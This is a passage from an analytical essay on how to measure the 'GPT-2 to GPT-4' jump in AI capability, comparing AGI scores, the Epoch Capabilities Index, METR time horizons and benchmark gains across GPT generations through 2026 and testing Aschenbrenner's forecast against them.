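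### Scoring models against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a more deliberate attempt that fixes the comparison group in advance. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The researchers start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, based on a century of statistical work on which test scores rise and fall together. They choose ten broad abilities, give each 10% of the total, and adapt tasks from human psychological tests. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand against the task descriptions. A score of 100% means AGI.

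| Ability (maximum 10%) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve word problems and calculus exercises | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
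| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from earlier | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

This table also weakens the case for the school-grade scale. GPT-4 scores 8 out of 10 for general knowledge but zero for remembering new things, which preschoolers do every day.

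Hendrycks and colleagues list no scores for GPT-2 or GPT-3, even on the framework's website. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-2 can't score below zero, so the jump between them is at most 27 points, less than the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Vision and hearing account for 10 of those 30 points, and visual and mixed-media working memory for another 2, so GPT-5's lead on tasks that need only text is at most 18 points. GPT-4's zero for vision is also questionable. Hendrycks and colleagues say that GPT-4 couldn't perceive images, but OpenAI's report shows it explaining a joke in a photograph. With the same credit for perception that GPT-5 received, GPT-4 would score 29%.

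The weights are the most disputable part of the scheme, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-4 would score 60% and GPT-5 97%. If only the other seven abilities counted, the scores would be 13% and 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total could mislead. A model that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

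Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores up at all, because strength in one ability then makes up for the absence of another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

score = (average of sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score on ability i as a share of its maximum, and p sets how heavily the formula penalizes low scores. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, so a model with scores of 100% and 25% on two abilities gets 62.5%. The same model gets 50% as p approaches 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, and 40% with p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58%, the figure he uses, to 24%. The gap between them shrinks from 31 points to 17, but the ratio of GPT-5's score to GPT-4's grows from about 2 to more than 3.

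Fourati's method also has an arbitrary element. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a millionth. GPT-5 has one zero, and this gives it a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with a thousandth would give about 31%, and nothing about the models favours either value. Fourati also argues that his scores are closer to the models' results on two hard reasoning benchmarks, but those percentages come from unrelated scales, and two near-matches are weak support.

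*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses a stricter reading of the definition, which requires parity across the whole profile. Under that reading, a model either meets the definition or does not, so there is no distance to measure.

The forum post *a bad definition of agi* criticises the choice of which aids the tests allow. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for the memory tasks because they think a search engine or database disguises a weakness. The post asks why models may still write out reasoning steps, which also uses one strength to cover for a weakness. GPT-5 wrote out reasoning steps for some of its answers. If it could also keep notes between sessions and got full marks for long-term memory storage as a result, its total would rise from 57% to 67% without any change to the model itself.

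## Comparing the jump with later generations

OpenAI has released two successors to GPT-4 with whole version numbers, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Forecasters can therefore try the measures used to size the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on a second period of progress.

### Four steps side by side

The table below treats each whole version number as one step. The compute figures, time horizons and ECI values up to GPT-5 come from Epoch AI, which gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 167 in September 2026. GPT-5's scores on HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article about GPT-5's reception.

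Several entries use stand-ins for the original models. The ECI uses InstructGPT in place of GPT-3, and METR tested a model called davinci-002 as GPT-3. GPT-2 had extra training before it was tested on MMLU. The SWE-bench score for GPT-4 is from GPT-4 Turbo, a version from late 2023. A blank cell marks a step without a comparable pair of figures.

| Yardstick | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra |
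|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 160 times | 68 times | 3 times | |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA's missing words | 8.6 to 3.0 | | | |
| MMLU, percentage points | 11.5 | 42.5 | a few | |
| HumanEval, percentage points | | 67 | 26 | |
| SWE-bench Verified, percentage points | | | 62 | |
| ECI, points | | 21 | 24 | 17 |
| METR time horizon, ratio | 4 times | 36 times | 25 times | |
| METR time horizon, minutes added | 0.1 | 5 | 132 | |
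| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, points | | | 30 | |
| Months between releases | 15 | 34 | 29 | 13 |

Only the calendar time row covers the whole span from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra. Compute, MMLU and time horizons cover the first three steps, and the ECI covers the last three. Forecasters want to compare progress from GPT-4 to Astra with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but of these four measures only the ECI can measure the later progress, and it can't measure the earlier jump.

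The blanks on the left are there because the tests either didn't exist yet or were so hard that early models would have scored about zero. Those on the right are there because newer models score near the maximum on the older tests, and because OpenAI has stopped disclosing how much went into its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no amounts.

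Where the rows overlap, compute and the ECI rank the steps differently. Each step is smaller than the one before it in compute, but the step to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the step to GPT-4 on the ECI. GPT-4 gained 21 index points over its predecessor with 1.8 OOMs more compute, while GPT-5 gained 24 points with 0.5 OOMs more. GPT-5's compute is uncertain, between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but even the top of that range is only one OOM above GPT-4.

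Raw compute is also a poor measure of recent models' relative capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month earlier, and it has a lower ECI (147.4 against 150) and a shorter time horizon than GPT-5. A forecaster who in 2023 defined the jump as a 10,000-fold rise in compute would now rank some models in the wrong order.

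### Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Epoch AI tried to compare two of these steps when GPT-5 came out. To capture what people saw as progress at the time, its researchers chose benchmarks that the AI community cited widely in each period, especially ones on which the earlier model had struggled. They subtracted the earlier model's score from the later one's and found large improvements in both cases.

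In the table, GPT-4's gains on MMLU and HumanEval, two tests of its time, look much like GPT-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified, but the way the tests are chosen almost guarantees this. A test qualifies only if the earlier model did badly on it, and people keep citing a test mostly while new models are improving on it. Each pair of models is therefore compared on tests that happen to span the distance between them, whether that distance is large or small. Swapping the tests would make either step look tiny, because the older pair would both score near the bottom of SWE-bench Verified and the newer pair would both score near the top of MMLU and HumanEval.

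Epoch AI calls its approach naive, accepts that percentage points are an imperfect measure, and says that the comparison is subjective without a far more thorough statistical analysis. It also couldn't get scores on three tests for GPT-4 as released in March 2023, so it used the June 2023 version on two of them and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a more substantial update, on the AIME practice papers. Because these later versions were probably better than the original, Epoch AI treats the resulting gains as loose lower bounds.

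The choice of GPT-4 version also affects comparisons on the combined index. GPT-4 as released has an ECI of 125.8, while the June 2023 version, which should have been a slight improvement, has 121.9. Measuring from the June version would increase the gap to GPT-5 from 24 points to 28.

### Ratios or minutes

METR's time horizon seems better suited to this comparison, because it has no ceiling at 100% and covers models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 with a single suite of tasks. Epoch AI reports that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that both steps fit the long-run trend.

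The second step is larger when measured in minutes added instead of as a ratio. The horizon went from 0.15 minutes to 5.4 and then to 137, so the first step added about 5 minutes and the second about 132, which is 25 times as much.

Comparing time horizons by subtraction can give strange results. METR measured a horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so by subtraction this one update was a greater advance than all earlier progress combined, and most people would disagree. Division fits intuition better. It also fits research on how long people take on tests, where harder problems tend to multiply the time needed rather than add a fixed amount. But someone who wants to know how many hours of paid work a model could take over has good reason to count minutes, since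 employers pay by the hour.

Even the ratios don't show whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's intervals run from 0.07 to 0.25 minutes for GPT-3, from 2.5 to 9.7 for GPT-4 and from 67 to 271 for GPT-5. Comparing opposite ends of these intervals gives a range of 10-fold to 140-fold for the first step and 7-fold to 110-fold for the second. The ratios also depend on METR's choice of tasks. METR revised its suite in January 2026, and the new values of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 for GPT-5 make the second step about 60-fold instead of 25-fold. A later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth.

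GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. The horizon grew 36-fold over the first step, doubling every 6.6 months, and 25-fold over the second, doubling every 6.2 months. The second step was smaller because OpenAI used the name GPT-5 sooner, not because progress had slowed.

### What a version number stands for

For a few years, GPT version numbers roughly tracked effective compute. The forecaster Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, describes an implicit pattern in which each half step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, meant about ten times more effective compute. A whole step therefore meant about 100 times more, which is about the size of Ord's GPT level. By that rule, GPT-5 should have been a base model with about ten times the effective compute of GPT-4.5.

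GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and many people were disappointed that it didn't beat the best models already available. It scored 137.2 on the ECI, 11 points above GPT-4 and almost exactly halfway to GPT-5, as its version number would suggest. That gain is larger than the 7 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a step that had astonished ChatGPT users. All of these scores have wide uncertainty intervals, so the halfway result may be luck. The reception clearly depended on how GPT-4.5 compared with other available models, not on its gain over GPT-4. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.3 two months earlier, and anyone choosing between the two would have noticed the difference.

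GPT-5 did not follow this rule. Epoch AI estimates that it used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, and less than GPT-4.5. Wildeford thought that computers big enough for a tenfold increase over GPT-4.5 would not exist until the end of 2025. He guessed from GPT-5's speed that OpenAI had built it on a smaller base model, probably GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. GPT-5 was also less like a single model than its predecessors, because a router sent each question either to a part that answered quickly or to one that reasoned at length.

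According to rumours that Wildeford repeats, OpenAI had considered giving the name GPT-5 to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 in turn, and each fell short of what it wanted. He thinks o1 deserved it most, because reasoning was the nearest thing to another change of the kind GPT-3 and GPT-4 had brought. Obsolete thinks that o3, which OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024, would have seemed worthier of it than the model that got it. The size of the step from GPT-4 to "GPT-5" would have depended on that decision:

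| Model that could have been GPT-5 | Released | ECI points above GPT-4 | Time horizon compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 16 | 7 times |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 11 | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 21 | 17 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 24 | 25 times |

The four models exist regardless of what OpenAI calls them, but the size of the step varies from 11 to 24 points. Aschenbrenner's jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 has the same weakness at its upper end, because OpenAI also chose which model to call GPT-4.

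The weakness got worse with GPT-6. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported ECI scores of 159 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. Most of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, at least 11 of 17 points, therefore came before the version number changed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Astra gained only 6 points over Sol on its own index, at two and a half times the price per token.

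### The split verdicts on GPT-5

Reviewers disagreed about GPT-5 partly because they compared it with different things. In the pessimistic coverage that Obsolete collects, New Scientist took GPT-5's modest gains as a sign that progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. When Obsolete asked the New Scientist reporter which benchmarks had improved less than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, he named MMLU and HumanEval, on which GPT-4 had already scored well. HumanEval scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 to 67% for GPT-4, so GPT-5 could gain at most 33 points.

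Obsolete considers GPT-5 a massive improvement on GPT-4, potentially comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and probably bigger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. Obsolete argues that critics compared GPT-4 with technology from before the chatbot industry existed, but compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old. GPT-4 also had more room to improve on its predecessors, because GPT-3 could barely follow instructions. Obsolete concedes that a new model can't add that many new capabilities again.

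Wildeford calls GPT-5 an incremental step in line with past trends. He cites Daniel Litt, a mathematician who found no noticeable improvement in his field. This is compatible with Obsolete's view, because small steps over 29 months add up to a large one, and people who had used each intermediate model never experienced the whole improvement at once.

The composite index that Obsolete quotes can't show how GPT-6 Astra compares. Artificial Analysis publishes a similar index, probably a later edition of the same one. In July 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now gives Astra 57, although Astra beat Sol by 6 points when the company compared them in September. The scale must have moved down in between as the company made its tests harder. Taken at face value, GPT-5's 69 would make it better than its successor. Comparing generations on this index requires old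 models' scores on the new tests, which brings back the linking problem that the ECI tries to solve.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 raise the question of what counts as the model. The test places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the rules. Humans solve essentially all of these environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, which erases that reasoning after each move so that every developer's model faces the same conditions.

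The standard score is fairer for comparing developers, and the other is closer to how people would use the model. A forecaster measuring a jump to GPT-6 has to choose one, just as a forecaster measuring the jump to GPT-4 had to choose between the base model and the assistant with tools.

Few tests can measure progress across two generations, because a test that measures the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 well will be saturated by GPT-7. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is an example. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on it in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Fable 5 scored 88%. Astra has since saturated it.

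The newest release in the series further complicates the comparison because much of its improvement is in cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and by 9 points on a science test, both at less than a third of the cost. A measure of capability would count only the points, but the lower cost may matter more to a business that could not afford to run GPT-6 Astra all day. Critics of GPT-5 mostly overlooked a similar advantage. Processing a million tokens cost $3.44 with GPT-5, compared with $37.50 with GPT-4.

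### The forecast of a second jump by 2027

More than three of the four and three-quarter years that Aschenbrenner allowed for a second jump have now passed. His forecast is doing well or badly depending on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | First jump, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Progress since GPT-4 | Second jump by the end of 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 3.3 to 4 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs by Grok 4 in 2025 | Unlikely |
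| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | Rates of 1 to 1.2 OOMs a year | Uncertain |
| Loss | Predicted fall of 0.38 | No published losses | Nobody can check |
| Benchmark scores | From floor to ceiling on some tests | The same on newer tests | Nobody can compare the sizes |
| ECI | Very roughly 25 to 57 points | 41 points by GPT-6 Astra | Likely |
| Time horizon, ratio | 134-fold | 134-fold by Claude Opus 4.6 | Already happened |
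| Time horizon, minutes | 5 minutes | 714 minutes by Claude Opus 4.6 | Happened 134 times over |
| AGI score | At most 27 points | 30 points by GPT-5 | Already happened |

The raw compute row doesn't count against Aschenbrenner, because he expected much of the growth to come from better algorithms. The earlier calculation, which used effective compute, put the end of the second jump between December 2026 and March 2029.

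The ECI row requires a guess about GPT-2, which has no position on the index. The earlier hand calculation from shared benchmarks put the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at between a sixth and about one and two-thirds times the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The step to GPT-4 is 21 ECI points, so the whole jump would be between 25 and 57. Astra's 41 points may already match it. At the 15 points a year that Epoch AI measured up to the end of 2025, the best model at the end of 2027 would be about 62 points above GPT-4, which exceeds that range. The estimate for InstructGPT is so uncertain, though, that the true jump could be more than twice as large.

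GPT-2 had a time horizon of 0.04 minutes, or about two and a half seconds, and GPT-4 had one of 5.36 minutes, which is 134 times as long. Another increase by the same factor would give 718 minutes, and METR measured 719 for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The evidence is too uncertain to support so close a match, because GPT-2's interval runs from almost zero to 0.13 minutes and Opus 4.6 was tested on the revised suite of tasks. If GPT-2's horizon was at the upper end of its interval, an equal jump from GPT-4 would reach only 221 minutes, which models passed in 2025. Toward the lower end, the factor grows without limit, so no later model could match it.

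The time-horizon result raises a different problem for the forecast. If the second jump arrived with Opus 4.6, it did not bring the automated AI researcher that Aschenbrenner expected. Either time horizon is the wrong measure, or one more jump from GPT-4 was not enough to automate AI research. His essay gives no way to tell which, because it never placed the AI researcher on any scale.

The rest of his description has held up fairly well. He expected models to change from chatbots to agents, think for longer before answering, and use a computer as a person does. OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, a few months after he wrote. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. He also predicted that models would master GPQA, a set of graduate-level science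 questions, within a generation or two. Experts score about 80% in their own fields, and Grok 4 passed that a year after his prediction.

Whether the outcome will arrive by the end of 2027 is still open. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, guessing that people may one day date AGI to about now, "and I think it might be about this model". OpenAI hasn't formally claimed this. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, called Astra a meaningful step change. It doesn't accept the score as proof of AGI, because real work isn't a closed puzzle with fixed rules.

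Astra's results on office work support that caution. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. Failing two tasks in five would be unacceptable in an employee, though Astra's speed might make it worth supervising. On AI research, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders that meets the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its safety framework. That rating, which is OpenAI's assessment of its own model, is a sign that models are getting closer to the job Aschenbrenner had in mind.

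### The case for a loose unit

Defenders of the unit can fairly answer that most of these objections are too strict. Armies used to measure distance in days' march. The length of a day's march varied with the road, the weather and the condition of the troops, so the unit was too imprecise for surveying a border, but it was good enough for working out how much food to carry. Similarly, a forecaster may only need a rough range and a trend that continues, and "another GPT-2 to GPT-4" is an easy way of saying that models will change a great deal within a few years.

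Forecasts based on trends have done well. Before METR tested GPT-5, Wildeford's model predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The ECI trend was similarly accurate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI fitted a rate of about 15.5 points a year, with a range of 13 to 18, to data ending in December 2025. Adding 13 months at that rate to GPT-5's score of 150 gives 167, which is Astra's score, and the ends of the range give 164 and 169. Neither forecast depended on the size of a generation or the name of OpenAI's next model.

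Both forecasts needed a scale on which progress looked steady, and both covered only a short period. A forecaster starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 and using the rate at the time, about 8 points a year, would have expected 155 in September 2026. The actual figure was 167, an error of about half the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If critics are right that newer tests exaggerate recent gains, some of the error comes from the index. Either way, the trend wasn't steady enough for a jump size measured in 2023 to still hold in 2026.

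*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that the trend may not last. METR had fitted its time horizons with a curve that keeps doubling. Ge and colleagues instead fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and found that the fastest growth had already passed in June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's. But they measured the error in minutes, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of the minutes. Errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the last few models and hardly at all on GPT-2 or GPT-3, so the comparison favours the curve fitted in minutes. The choice between ratios and minutes affects whether progress appears to be levelling off, as well as which of the two steps appears larger.

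Later measurements don't fit that particular curve. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height when growth is fastest. Here that point fell in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the curve would level off at about 200. Epoch AI lists 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, released that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 719.

Ge and colleagues also offer a second version, which has held up better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and puts the fastest growth of base models in November 2024 and of reasoning in June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this account, the trend stayed steady because a new kind of improvement took over as each earlier one ran out. The version's forecasts stay close to METR's until about July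 2026, so measurements from early 2026 can't show which is right. Astra's ECI of 167 two months later shows no sign of levelling off, although the ECI isn't a time horizon and two months is a short test. Ge and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out continued exponential growth. They say that the data alone can't settle the matter, and that it depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as big as reasoning.

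The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came mostly from pre-training on more compute, while much of the progress since has come from reasoning. This matters for the loose unit because a forecaster who extends the trend for another four years is assuming that a third source of progress will arrive in time. One may well arrive, as one has before, but the size of the jump is no evidence about whether it will.
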